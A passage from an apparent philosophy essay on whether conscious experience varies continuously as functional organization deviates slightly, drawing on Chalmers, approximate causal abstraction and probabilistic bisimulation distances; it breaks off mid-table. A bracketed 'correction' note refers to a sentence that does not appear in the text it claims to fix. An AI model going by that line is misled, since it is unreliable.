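# Approximate sameness of functional organization and whether experience varies continuously with it

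## Same organization, and the question that near-sameness raises

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what causes it, how it interacts with other states, and what behavior it leads to. The physical material matters only for its ability to support these relations. Functionalists about consciousness extend this view to experience, holding that a silicon copy of a brain would have the same experiences as the original if its parts affected one another exactly as the neurons do.

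Nobody is likely to build an exact copy of anything as complicated as a brain, so functionalists need to say something about systems whose organization nearly matches that of a conscious being. Such a system might have nearly the same experience or none at all, or it might be indeterminate whether the system is conscious.

Experience here means phenomenal character, which philosophers, following Thomas Nagel, describe as what it is like to have an experience, such as seeing a red shirt or having a throbbing headache. Philosophers also call these felt qualities qualia. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2012) separates phenomenal properties from psychological ones such as learning and belief, which concern what a mind does rather than how it feels. Near-sameness is not much of a puzzle for psychological properties. A copy of a brain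 that misfiles one memory in a thousand remembers slightly worse than the original, and a psychologist could measure by how much. No comparable test exists for whether the copy's headaches feel slightly different.

### Components, states and dependencies

A functional organization is a pattern of causal dependence among a system's parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) specifies a functional organization using only three things: a number of abstract components, a number of possible states for each component, and a set of dependency relations. These relations fix how each component's next state depends on the inputs and on the previous states of all the components, and how the outputs depend on the components. A physical system realizes the organization if it can be divided into the right number of parts, each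 with the right number of possible states, and those parts causally affect one another as the dependency relations specify.

The formal version is the combinatorial state automaton. Its total state is a list (a vector) of component states, or substates, and each component has its own rule:

new state of component *i* = *f*ᵢ(all the old component states, all the inputs)

with similar rules for the outputs. A physical system implements the automaton when some mapping pairs its parts and their physical states with the formal components and substates, in such a way that being in the physical counterpart of any formal state reliably causes the system to move to the counterpart of the next one.

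The state is described with a list because a single label for the whole state, though simpler, can fail to distinguish machines that work differently inside. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) compares two machines. One outputs zero whatever number it receives. The other works out whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. With single labels for whole states, the first machine implements the second as soon as someone attaches a dial and a record of past inputs to it, which is absurd if the description is meant to capture what goes on inside. With a list, each component must correspond to a separate physical region and vary independently of the others. The same trick then needs a system that multiplies in size at every step and would soon be larger than the known universe.

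### A device with two parts

Take a device with two components, A and B, each of which can be in state 0 or state 1, one input that is also 0 or 1, and one output. Component A copies the latest input. Component B flips if A was at 1 and otherwise stays as it was. The output is whatever B was. Here is the whole organization:

| A | B | Input | New A | New B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
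| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If both components start at 0, the device tracks, with a short delay, whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. Relays, a pair of levers, or two people raising and lowering flags could realize this table.

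The two-part device, which nobody supposes has experiences, is a simple stand-in for a table with a component for every neuron. That table would be too large to write down. Chalmers calculates that even an automaton with 1,000 components, each with ten substates, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible total states, and its table needs at least one row per state.

### The principle of organizational invariance

Under Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, if a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same functional organization, at a fine enough grain, has qualitatively identical experiences. He means this as a claim about the laws of nature in our world. A silicon duplicate with no inner life may be conceivable, but he argues that it could not actually occur.

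The clause about grain is needed because every system has many organizations, depending on how finely it is divided. At a very coarse level, a brain is two hemispheres with a few states between them, and many things unlike brains could share that organization. Chalmers requires a description fine enough to determine the system's behavioral capacities and dispositions. For brains, he thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough and a coarser one might be too. In the two-part device, "A copies the latest input" correctly describes part of the organization, but it is too coarse because it doesn't determine the output.

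To be functional isomorphs, two systems must have the same table and also be in corresponding states at the time in question. Chalmers adds the second condition because a sleeping twin might have the same organization as a waking one but clearly does not have the same experiences. Two copies of the device above, one with both components at 0 and the other with both at 1, fail this condition although their tables are identical. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, defines isomorphs just as strictly, as systems that have exactly the same behavioral capacities and are in corresponding states at corresponding times.

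Write O(*x*) for the fine-grained organization of a system *x* together with its current state, and E(*x*) for the phenomenal character of its experience. For any conscious *x*, the principle is then

O(*x*) = O(*y*) implies E(*x*) = E(*y*).

The principle implies that experience is a function of organization, but it allows that function to change smoothly, jump at some points, or jump at every point.

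### One altered entry

Suppose the new state of B in the bottom row, where A, B and the input are all 1, is 1 instead of 0. The other 23 entries on the right-hand side of the table stay the same.

The altered device has a different organization, and no relabeling of states will make it the same. When the input stays at 1, the original device alternates forever between two total states, while the altered device settles into one and stays there. If the original were conscious, the principle would imply that any exact realization of its table, in the corresponding state, has the same experience. It would not imply that the altered device's experience is the same, similar, different or absent, because the two devices do not have the same organization.

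Chalmers applies his principle only to systems with the same functional organization. John Searle had suggested that a patient whose neurons were replaced with silicon might slowly become paralyzed. Chalmers answered that if the silicon fails to duplicate the original organization, "the principle does not even come into play". This is a fair reply about paralysis, but it also means that the principle doesn't apply if a chip makes one mistake a year.

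A chip with one altered row in its state-transition table differs in organization from the original even if the error never shows. Suppose the altered row applies only when the chip receives two 1s in succession. If both devices start in the same state and receive the same inputs, and those inputs never include two 1s in succession, they will pass through identical states and give identical outputs. Their organization still differs because implementing an automaton means satisfying every row of its table, including rows that a particular run never reaches.

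Hilary Putnam had argued that a rock implements every finite automaton that lacks inputs, since one can pair the rock's successive states with those of the automaton. Chalmers blocks this argument by requiring the right transitions in situations that do not arise as well as in those that do. A functionalist who dropped that requirement and counted only the transitions that occur would lose this reply to Putnam. Chalmers does loosen the requirement slightly in a parenthesis, saying that a system in a given state must make the right transition in all situations, "or perhaps most". He does not say how many count as most, or what happens to a mind when the number falls slightly short.

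### Why near misses are the normal case

Real brains contain background noise, and any replacement part or simulation has errors of its own. Some of this is harmless under the definitions already given, because a formal state corresponds to a whole group of physical states, and a voltage can drift a little without leaving its group. But a voltage near the edge of its group can drift out of it, and with billions of components, some will presumably be near an edge.

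A description of functional organization can also include noise. Chalmers notes that small changes to the definitions yield probabilistic automata, whose tables give the chance of each next state. A neuron that fires on 30 percent of occasions then has 0.30 in its table, so its unreliability is part of the organization. This accounts for noise, but two systems must still have exactly the same probabilities to share an organization, and a chip that fires on 31 percent of occasions has a different table.

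Chalmers also discusses imprecision in answering the objection that brains are continuous and that an automaton with discrete states could only approximate them. He replies that the workings of a mind cannot plausibly depend on the tenth decimal place of some quantity, because noise would swamp such small differences. A discrete simulation may not do exactly what a given brain does on a given occasion, but it will do something the brain might have done had the noise been a little different. This seems right for cognitive capacities by engineering standards, since a simulation that reasons and remembers within the brain's own range of variation does so well enough. But it doesn't establish that the simulation would have the same experience, because the invariance principle applies to systems with the same organization, and the simulation only approximates the brain's. Extending the principle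 to the simulation requires a further premise about how experience responds to changes in organization.

[Correction to the paragraph above: the sentence beginning "As a claim about cognitive capacities" came out garbled. It should read: "As a claim about cognitive capacities this is plausible: a simulation that reasons and remembers within the brain's own range of variation reasons and remembers well enough."]

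Without such a premise, the principle could be true and yet apply to no machine. Mogensen observes that the principle is consistent with the hypothesis that the laws of nature allow no functional isomorph of a conscious brain except one built of neurons, glia and the like. If that hypothesis is true, a silicon system could at best approximate the brain's functional organization.

Other definitions of organization face the same difficulty. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Canonical Functionalism*, count two internal states as the same functional state only if no sequence of future inputs, however long, would lead to different outputs. They call this complete equivalence an idealization and expect empirical work to need approximate or coarse-grained versions. An approximate version would show how much two organizations differ, but would not by itself show how much the experiences differ.

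Some critics think that functionalists undermine their own view if they accept that a copy's experience would be merely similar to the original's. The online essay *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* argues that if a simulation's experience differs from the original's, the program does not fully specify the experience, and other details such as hardware must matter. That inference is sound when both systems run the same program. But if the copy is imperfect, the organizations also differ, and a functionalist can attribute the difference in experience to that.

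### Three answers

A near-isomorph is a system whose functional organization differs slightly, on some stated measure, from that of another. The measure needs stating because a difference can be slight on one measure and large on another. The altered device is very close to the original by a count of entries, since only one of 24 is wrong. But how often it uses the row with the wrong entry depends on the input. The device soon reaches that row and stays there if the input remains at 1, but never reaches it if the input never contains two consecutive 1s.

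Given some measure of how far a system's functional organization deviates from the original, there are three main possibilities for its experience. Small deviations might bring only small differences in experience, or none. There might instead be a sharp threshold, where one tiny further deviation takes the system from rich experience to none. Or there might be a range of deviations over which it is indeterminate whether the system is conscious.

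The candidates can be combined. What an experience is like might shift gradually over most of the range, while experience itself ends at a threshold or in a zone where its presence is indeterminate. The choice among them also affects the case for the invariance principle, which Chalmers defends by imagining neurons replaced one at a time by chips that copy them perfectly. If the chips copy them imperfectly, each replacement changes the organization as well as the material, so a change in experience no longer counts against the principle.

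## Measuring similarity by intervention: approximate causal abstraction

Counting wrong entries in a table is a crude measure of how much two organizations differ, because it ignores how often a device uses each entry. Researchers who study causal models have developed better measures, which compare what two systems would do if someone changed the states of their parts. These measures suit functionalism well, because the usual way to find out what depends on what is to change one thing and see what else changes.

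### Two routes to the same answer

A causal model has a set of variables, possible values for each, and equations that each determine one variable's value from the values of others. Some variables get their values from outside the model, as room temperature might in a model of a circuit. A context is a setting of all these outside variables. An intervention sets some of the other variables to chosen values, overriding their equations and leaving the rest unchanged. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that combinatorial state automata fit this format easily, with components as variables. A component that affects its own later states is represented by a separate variable at each time step.

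Suppose a ring has three components, A, B and C, each with a value of 0 or 1. At each step A takes B's old value, B takes C's and C takes A's, so the pattern of 0s and 1s moves round the ring. An engineer could build this ring from three electrical parts with voltages between 0 and 5 volts. The fine model describes the voltages, and the coarse model describes only the 0s and 1s. A map from fine states to coarse states sends any voltage below 2.5 to 0 and any other voltage to 1. It also translates interventions, so forcing the first part to 3.8 volts and forcing it to 4.1 volts both count as setting A to 1.

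The engineer can now predict the coarse result of an intervention by two routes. She can force the voltages, run the hardware, and translate the resulting voltages into 0s and 1s. Or she can translate the forced voltages first and then apply the ring's rules. The coarse model is an exact abstraction of the fine one if the two routes end in the same coarse state in every context and for every allowed intervention. Write L for the fine model, H for the coarse one, τ for the map, *u* for a context, *i* for an intervention, and *u*′ and *i*′ for their coarse translations. The condition is then

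τ(L(*u*, *i*)) = H(*u*′, *i*′).

Only some interventions are allowed because some changes to the fine model have no counterpart in the coarse model. For example, if each component consisted of two wires, fixing the value of one wire alone might not correspond to setting the component to any value.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) treats agreement between the two routes as the basic rule of abstraction and shows that many definitions in the literature are versions of it. Geiger and colleagues use abstraction to define implementation. On their account, a physical system implements a computation if the computation's causal model is an abstraction of the system's, once the analyst has redescribed the fine-grained variables in some permitted way. They see this as a precise form of Chalmers's idea that an implementation mirrors the causal structure of an automaton.

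### When the routes disagree slightly

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, relax the condition, because they think that high-level models in science are in general only approximately right. The ideal gas law, for example, is inaccurate for real gases and still extremely useful. They begin with a distance *d* between coarse states, such as the share of components on which two states differ. For each context and each allowed intervention, they measure the distance between the end points of the two routes. The error of the abstraction is the largest of these distances:

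error(L, H) = min over context maps of [ max over *u* and *i* of *d*( τ(L(*u*, *i*)), H(*u*′, *i*′) ) ].

The minimum selects the translation of contexts that makes the error smallest. If that error is at most α, the coarse model H is an α-approximate abstraction of L. If it is zero, the abstraction is exact.

Taking the worst case over contexts is severe because a single unusual context can determine the score. When contexts have probabilities, Beckers and colleagues therefore replace the largest distance over contexts with the expected distance, while still taking the worst case over interventions. They also define a version for people who care only about serious discrepancies, which gives the probability that the difference exceeds a chosen size.

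A further refinement assigns weights to the different fine interventions that implement the same coarse one. For example, someone could in principle set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but heaters don't work like that, so a modeler can give this intervention very little weight. The score is still the worst case over coarse interventions.

Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) write in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* that earlier methods typically hold the distribution of outside conditions fixed and take either an average or a worst case over interventions. Their method averages over interventions but takes the worst case over a range of plausible outside conditions. Lorenz and Tull find no consensus on which notion of abstraction suits which situation.

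### Whether a near match is an altered exact match

It would help a functionalist if every near-isomorph were an exact isomorph with a small change made to it. Beckers and colleagues asked, more generally, whether one can always split an approximate abstraction into an exact abstraction and an approximation.

If a coarse model is an exact abstraction of a fine one, changing the coarse model's equations so that its predictions move by at most α gives an α-approximate abstraction. Changing the fine model instead can produce a much larger error in the coarse model than in the fine one, because distances between fine states need not be related to distances between coarse states. For example, when a part drifts across a threshold from 2.51 to 2.49 volts, its voltage barely changes but its coarse value flips.

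Splitting does not always work. Suppose X₁ sets X₂ and X₂ sets X₃ in the fine model, and the map combines X₁ and X₃ into one coarse variable. That coarse variable then both affects X₂ and depends on it. The framework excludes causal loops, so no rewriting of the coarse equations will make them match the fine model exactly.

Beckers and colleagues call a map constructive when each coarse variable gets its value from its own separate group of fine variables. For such maps, a theorem shows that the fine model's equations can always be changed, keeping the same variables, so that the coarse model matches it exactly. So if a silicon device nearly matches a brain's organization part by part, some possible device with the same parts, affecting one another differently, matches it exactly. But the theorem doesn't limit how much the two devices' equations differ, so it doesn't justify treating a near-isomorph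 as a slightly altered isomorph.

### Two faulty copies of the ring

Suppose the engineer makes two faulty copies of the ring. The all-ones copy has one wrong transition, from all three components at 1 to all three at 0. In the stuck copy, C goes to 0 whatever A was. The table gives the state of A, B and C after one step.

| Start | Correct ring | All-ones copy | Stuck copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 | 000 |
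| 001 | 010 | 010 | 010 |
| 010 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 011 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 100 | 001 | 001 | 000 |
| 101 | 011 | 011 | 010 |
| 110 | 101 | 101 | 100 |
| 111 | 111 | 000 | 110 |

Suppose the allowed interventions are the eight ways of setting all three components at the start, and the distance is the share of components that are wrong one step later. The all-ones copy gets all three components wrong after one intervention and none wrong after the other seven, so its worst-case error is 1 and its average error is 1/8. The stuck copy gets one component wrong after four of the eight interventions, so its worst-case error is 1/3 and its average error is 4/8 × 1/3 = 1/6. The stuck copy is therefore closer to the ring by worst-case error, but the all-ones copy is closer by average error.

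Both scores are correct, but one reflects how badly a copy can fail and the other how much it fails overall. There is no obvious reason why experience should follow either. The stuck copy has lost a causal connection, since no intervention on A makes any difference to C. The all-ones copy keeps every connection in the ring and gains six more, because each component's next value now depends on all three old values. Beckers and colleagues discuss an older measure that counts the connections on which two models differ. It would give the stuck copy a score of 1 and the all-ones copy a score of 6.

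The scores change with other choices too:

- **The distance on states.** If any wrong component makes the whole state count as wrong, both copies have a worst-case error of 1, and their averages become 0.125 for the all-ones copy and 0.5 for the stuck copy.
- **The weights.** If the start 111 has more than 3/17 of the total weight (about 18 percent) and the other seven starts share the rest equally, the stuck copy becomes the closer one on average as well.
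- **The interventions counted.** If 111 is not an allowed start, the all-ones copy has no error at all and is an exact implementation of the ring.
- **The map.** Suppose that C in the stuck copy does respond to A, but rises only to 2.2 volts. If the engineer only ever forces voltages to 0 or 5, then moving the cutoff from 2.5 volts to 2 removes every error, although nobody has touched the hardware.
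- **The time allowed.** After three steps the correct ring is back where it started, while the stuck copy is at 000 from every start. Its worst-case error is then 1 and its average error 0.5. The all-ones copy still scores 1 and 0.125.

Beckers and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of distance open, because researchers are interested in different things. Someone who doesn't care whether a model gets a person's height right can give height a weight of zero. Someone proposing a theory of consciousness can't choose the distance this way. If small organizational differences are supposed to bring small differences in experience, the distance has to reflect whatever experience depends on, and researchers' interests don't determine what that is.

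### What an average can hide

Researchers mostly test these measures on artificial neural networks and simulated systems, where they can read and set every internal value. A common score for networks is interchange intervention accuracy. The researcher runs a network on one input, copies an internal value from that run into a run on another input, and checks whether the output matches the coarse model's prediction. The score is the share of these trials in which it does.

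Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) show in *Bucketing the Good Apples* that a single figure of this kind can be misleading. They trained a small language model, GPT-2-small, to judge whether statements of the form "(P and Q) or R" are true. They then tested the hypothesis that a particular place inside the network holds the final answer, and about 78 percent of swaps gave the predicted result. The hypothesis could be correct apart from random lapses. To check this, they linked each pair of inputs for which swaps worked in both directions and looked for densely linked groups.

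The inputs fell into two groups, those where P and Q were both true and those where they were not. Swaps nearly always worked within a group but mostly failed between groups. The chosen place seems to track only R. When P and Q are not both true, the answer is the same as R, so a record of R is also a record of the answer. But when P and Q are true and R is false, the correct answer is "true", and copying the value from such an input carries over "false" instead.

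Two brain replicas could have the same average error of 1 percent but differ in where the errors occur. One might have small errors spread over everything it does, while the other matches the brain exactly in vision and hearing but has the wrong organization in whatever underlies pain. If experience depends on organization, the two replicas should differ greatly in what they feel.

Interchange intervention accuracy can also be perfect when intermediate variables violate the coarse model, because it checks only outputs, as Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They compared more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems, including a gas, a predator-prey population and an early microprocessor. Each system had a coarse explanation known to be right and others known to be wrong. Only intervention-based measures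 reliably distinguished the right explanations from the wrong ones. Their own measure, causal abstraction error, did best. It averages the mismatch between the two routes and also disturbs the fine variables that the map leaves out.

That last check matters for brains because using a map that includes only neurons means assuming that glia, the brain's other main cells, make no difference to the organization. We can test this by disturbing the glia and seeing whether the neurons' behavior departs from the coarse model.

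### Transitions that never happen

Moving a pattern round the ring never changes how many 1s it contains, so neither the correct ring nor the all-ones copy ever reaches 111 unless it starts there. If the copy starts in any other state and is left alone, it will always behave correctly.

Chalmers notes that the philosopher Tim Maudlin asked in 1989 whether such a fault could affect experience. If someone blocks a connection in a part of the system that is currently static, the system would respond differently in some other situation, but nothing that is actually happening changes. Maudlin thought it implausible that this could change or remove an experience. Chalmers counts unexercised transitions as part of a system's organization. His reason is that a videotape of a person's life, or a wind-up toy, could go through the same sequence of states as the person, but would not be a cognitive system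 because it could not have gone through any other sequence. He grants that Maudlin's argument needs separate treatment.

If unexercised transitions are ignored, experience can depend only on the trace of an automaton's run, meaning the sequence of states it actually passes through. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues against Chalmers that every open physical system implements such a trace over a finite stretch of time. If so, and if some automaton's trace is enough for experience, then experience is everywhere.

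Approximate abstraction allows a compromise in which unexercised transitions count but remote ones get little weight. The all-ones copy would then be very close to the ring but not identical to it, which seems about right. The worst-case score doesn't allow this, because one faulty row in a table of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ rows can give an error of 1, the same as for a device that gets everything wrong. The equally weighted average has the opposite problem. It puts a copy with one faulty row at a distance of at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, even if the brain enters the state for that row every morning.

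The natural remedy, weighting each state by how likely the system is to enter it, makes the distance between systems depend partly on their surroundings. If a copy has a fault that only a certain condition triggers, moving the copy to a place where that condition is common increases its distance from the original, even before the fault has ever occurred and with no change inside the copy. If experience varied with this distance, it would depend partly on what is likely to happen to a system. Most functionalists would presumably want to avoid that, so they would need weights that come from the system itself, which none of the measures described here provides.

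Méloux and colleagues found that if a coarse model is wrong on a fraction *p* of cases, the number of sampled interventions needed to detect the mistake grows in proportion to 1/*p*, regardless of the network's size. A fault that appears in one state in a trillion would take on the order of a trillion trials to find, so no feasible test of a brain replica could rule out such faults.

### Whether tolerance lets in too much

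One way to use an approximate measure is to set a tolerance and say that a system has a given organization if its error is below that tolerance. Chalmers's allowance for systems that make the right transition in most situations suggests something like this. The danger is that a tolerance will bring back Putnam's problem, in which even a rock counts as implementing any finite automaton.

Suppose a rock has three marks, each with two possible positions, that stay wherever someone puts them. Chalmers uses marks on rocks as an example of a part that holds any state it is given. After one step, the marks match the ring if they started at 000 or 111, but two of the three are wrong from each of the other six starting states. Their average error is 6/8 × 2/3, or 0.5, so the rock would count as a ring at a tolerance of 0.5. A device that set its components by tossing coins would have the same expected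 error.

A tolerance that sounds strict can still let in a system in which no part affects any other. Suppose an automaton has a million components, of which only one in a hundred changes in a typical step. A million inert marks set to the automaton's starting state will still match it on 99 percent of components after such a step. If the average gives nearly all its weight to typical states, the marks have an error of about 0.01, so a tolerance of 1 percent would let them in. A tolerance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well inert matter scores on the same measure. It would help to score only the components that ought to change, or to score over many steps.

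Overly flexible maps are a separate problem, because they can make even a perfect score worthless. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if there is no limit on the map's complexity. They also reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights, using the task of identifying the indirect object of a sentence. Requiring the maps to be linear avoids the problem, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in a map for a better score.

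Chalmers's requirement that each component correspond to a separate physical region is much like requiring a constructive map, and it rules out scrambling the fine variables before dividing them up. It may rule out too much. Geiger and colleagues report that no one could find a constructive match between the obvious algorithm and a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The network did match once the researchers rotated the coordinates they used to describe its internal states. Chalmers also worries that his condition is too strict, since a computer with virtual memory may store one component in different places at different times.

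In response to the result about unrestricted maps, Geiger and colleagues keep their permissive definition of implementation and argue that contrived implementations are merely poor explanations, because they don't help anyone predict what a system will do in new circumstances. This is a reasonable position about explanation, but it doesn't help a functionalist about consciousness, because whether a system is in pain should not depend on which description of it people find useful.

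Allowing a tolerance also increases the number of organizations a single system has. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, worries that one system may implement several automata at once, and so may have several minds if implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind. Any system well within the tolerance for one organization is also within it for many slightly different ones, and it would seem to have the experience that goes with each.

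A functionalist can avoid both the rock and the crowd of minds by dropping the tolerance and treating the error as a distance between two organizations. Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that follows a simple circuit except on one pair of inputs. They say that, strictly, it implements a different circuit with that exception built in. They allow that the simpler circuit might still explain the network better, but a theory of experience can set that aside and use the organization the system exactly has. On this reading, the all-ones copy exactly implements an automaton that sends 111 to 000, and the score is that automaton's distance from the ring, which is 0.125 on average or 1 in the worst case.

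## Measuring similarity step by step: bisimulation distances

An abstraction error depends on when it is measured, so the stuck copy of the ring had a larger average error after three steps than after one. Computer scientists who check protocols and randomized programs have measures that compare everything two systems might do from now on, so no time has to be chosen. These measures start from bisimulation, an exact kind of match.

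### Matching states

A labelled Markov chain is a system that moves from state to state at random, with a fixed probability for each move. Each state has a label recording whatever counts as observable about it. A bisimulation sorts the states into groups so that any two states in a group have the same label and the same probability of moving next into each group. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in the same group. Bisimilar states look alike now, move with equal probability to states that look alike, and so on without end. To compare two machines, we treat them as a single system and check whether their current states are bisimilar.

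The meaning of the match depends on the labels. Chalmers describes two machines that always output zero, only one of which works out whether its input is prime. These machines are bisimilar if the label records only the output. A functionalist who cares about fine-grained organization therefore needs labels that list the states of the components.

Scheutz (2001) argues in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?* that the implementation of a computation by a physical system should be defined by bisimulation rather than by a strict one-to-one correspondence between physical and computational states. On his definition, bisimilar systems implement the same computations even if their causal structures differ in complexity. He leaves open what this means for functionalism.

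A small change in a probability can also break bisimilarity. van Breugel (2017), in *Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distances*, imagines someone modeling a biased coin from a million tosses, 485,421 of which land heads. She sets the chance of heads at 48/100, then changes it to 485/1000 after 100 million tosses give her a better estimate. If heads and tails lead to states with different labels, the new model's tossing state is bisimilar neither to that of a fair coin nor to that of her earlier model, even though both of her models describe the same coin. If heads and tails lead to bisimilar states, the bias makes no difference because their probabilities are added together. Otherwise, bisimilarity requires the probabilities to match exactly.

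### Building the distance

Giacalone, Jou and Smolka pointed out this brittleness in 1990 and proposed replacing the yes-or-no answer with a number from 0 to 1. The most widely studied such number is now the bisimilarity distance, which Josée Desharnais and three colleagues introduced in 1999. It can be built in three steps.

The first step concerns labels. Two states with different labels are at distance 1, the maximum.

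If the labels agree, the next step is to compare where the two states lead by running the two systems side by side. Their random outcomes should not be treated as independent, because even two identical fair coins disagree half the time when tossed independently. The definition therefore allows any coupling, which is a joint way of running both systems that preserves each one's own probabilities but may correlate their outcomes. A fair coin and one that lands heads 48 percent of the time can be coupled so that both show heads with probability 0.48 and both show tails with probability 0.50, which leaves a disagreement of 0.02. No coupling gives less disagreement, so the two tossing states are at distance 0.02. If two states each lead to their respective toss half the time, and otherwise to states that match exactly, the distance between them is 0.01.

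In general, write *d*(*s*, *t*) for the distance between states *s* and *t*, and ω(*u*, *v*) for the probability that a coupling sends the pair to *u* and *v*. Then

*d*(*s*, *t*) = 1 if the labels of *s* and *t* differ, and otherwise

*d*(*s*, *t*) = min over couplings ω of [ sum over *u* and *v* of ω(*u*, *v*) × *d*(*u*, *v*) ].

The last step is to choose a solution, because the rule defines distances in terms of other distances and may have more than one solution in a system that can return to an earlier state. For example, if two states have the same label and each leads only back to itself, the rule reduces to *d* = *d*, which any number satisfies. The definition uses the smallest solution, called the least fixed point. One can approach it by setting every distance between states with the same label to 0 and then applying the rule repeatedly. The two states in the example get distance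 0, which is correct because no difference between them ever appears.

*Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) describes the same number more plainly, as the smallest chance, over all ways of running the two systems jointly, that they ever show different labels. The number is 0 exactly when the states are bisimilar.

The distance depends only on states that the system can reach from its current state. The all-ones copy of the ring, started at 001, is at distance 0 from the correct ring even if the labels list all three components, because it never reaches its one faulty transition. Started at 111, it is at distance 1. But in versions of the distance for systems that respond to outside actions, such as the one in Castiglioni, Gebler and Tini's *Logical Characterization of Bisimulation Metrics* (2016), the rule takes the largest difference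 over all available actions. A response therefore counts in full even if nobody ever elicits it, which fits Chalmers's requirement that an implementation get unexercised transitions right.

### Three pairs of coins

Fatmi and colleagues use coins to show how the distance responds to small errors. In their first example, one system tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and then stops. The other does the same with a coin that lands tails with probability 0.5 + *e*. The best coupling has both coins land tails with probability 0.5 and both land heads with probability 0.5 − *e*, so they disagree with probability *e*. After two heads, the systems are back where they started. Writing *D* for the distance,

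*D* = *e* + (0.5 − *e*)*D*, so *D* = *e* / (0.5 + *e*).

A bias of 1/8 gives a distance of 1/5. The distance is at most 2*e*, so it goes to zero as the bias *e* does.

The second example compares a state that shows heads forever with one that shows heads but moves to tails with probability *e* at each step. Until that happens the pair is back where it started, so

*D* = *e* + (1 − *e*)*D*.

If *e* is greater than 0, the only solution is *D* = 1. If *e* is 0, the equation becomes *D* = *D*, and the smallest solution is 0. The distance therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as there is any chance of leaving the loop. This happens even if the chance is one in a billion per step, because a system with that chance at every step is certain to leave eventually.

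The distance can jump even without a new transition. In the third example, one system tosses a fair coin forever and the other tosses a slightly biased one. However the two are coupled, they disagree with probability at least *e* at each step, so they are certain to disagree eventually and the distance is again 1. Yet when *e* is 0.001, the long-run share of tails is 50 percent for one coin and 50.1 percent for the other. A distance of 1 means that a difference is certain to appear at some time, but the difference may be slight.

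Averaging over time would capture how slight the difference between the two coins is. In *Continuity Properties of Distances for Markov Processes* (2014), Jaeger, Mao and colleagues consider a measure of difference per step, which for these coins is about 2*e*² when *e* is small. But averaging over an endless run removes any difference confined to a finite stretch, so this measure can be 0 for two systems that differ only at the beginning. It would be an odd choice for comparing minds with finite lives.

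### Which exact matches tolerate error

The distance starts at 0 in all three examples but stays near 0 only in the first. This depends on whether the two runs ever merge. Fatmi and colleagues call two states robustly bisimilar if some coupling makes them certain to eventually reach the same state. When *e* is 0, the coins that stop at tails are robustly bisimilar because both runs end in the same tails state. The two loops are not, because they are separate states and neither run leaves its own.

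Merging protects the match between two runs because an error in a state they share affects both equally and so cannot make them diverge. If the runs never merge, an error at any step can make them diverge.

Fatmi and colleagues (2025) proved that robust bisimilarity is enough for continuity. If two states are robustly bisimilar, the distance between them can be kept as small as one likes by making the errors in the transition probabilities small enough. They also conjectured the converse, which they proved in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026). The distance between two bisimilar states is therefore continuous if and only if the states are robustly bisimilar.

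The theorem extends to states that already differ. If two states are at distance *d*, some coupling keeps their labels in agreement forever with probability 1 − *d*. The distance is continuous exactly when some coupling makes the runs merge with that same probability, so that every run that avoids disagreement also merges. Otherwise, an arbitrarily small error can destroy some of the agreement. In one of the paper's examples, such an error moves a pair from distance 0.25 to 0.75. How large these jumps can be in general is an open question.

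An algorithm can test any pair for continuity in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of states. Fatmi and colleagues ran their algorithm on standard benchmark models. The distance was continuous for every pair of states in many of them, but for only 8 to 35 percent of pairs in models of a retransmission protocol. In one protocol model tested in the 2025 paper, many bisimilar states were not robustly bisimilar. Merging all bisimilar states reduced the model from 1,349 states to 10, while merging only the robustly bisimilar ones left 711.

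A brain and its silicon copy are separate machines, so their runs can never merge unless the model gives them a shared state. Without one, the theorem implies that even a perfect copy is bisimilar to the original but not robustly so, and some arbitrarily small errors would make the distance jump. The model could instead include a permanent "off" state that both machines share and are certain to reach. A perfect copy would then be robustly bisimilar to the original, and the distance between them would be continuous, so sufficiently small errors would change it only slightly.

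### Limiting the future

One can also remove the jump by changing how much the future counts. A horizon of *T* steps ignores anything that happens later. In the second coin example, the chance that the leaky state has left its loop within *T* steps is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*T*,

which is roughly *Te* when *Te* is small.

A discount makes later differences count for less without ignoring them altogether. At each step, the rule multiplies the expected distance between the next states by a factor *r* below 1. Desharnais and her colleagues included such a factor in their original definition, and *r* = 1 is the special case that produces the jump. For the leaky state,

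*D* = *r*[*e* + (1 − *e*)*D*], so *D* = *re* / (1 − *r*(1 − *e*)).

For very small *e*, this is about *e* × *r*/(1 − *r*). The effect is the same as if both machines had a 1 − *r* chance of shutting down together before each step.

| Chance of leaving per step | No limit | *T* = 100 | *T* = 1,000,000 | *r* = 0.99 | *r* = 0.999999 |
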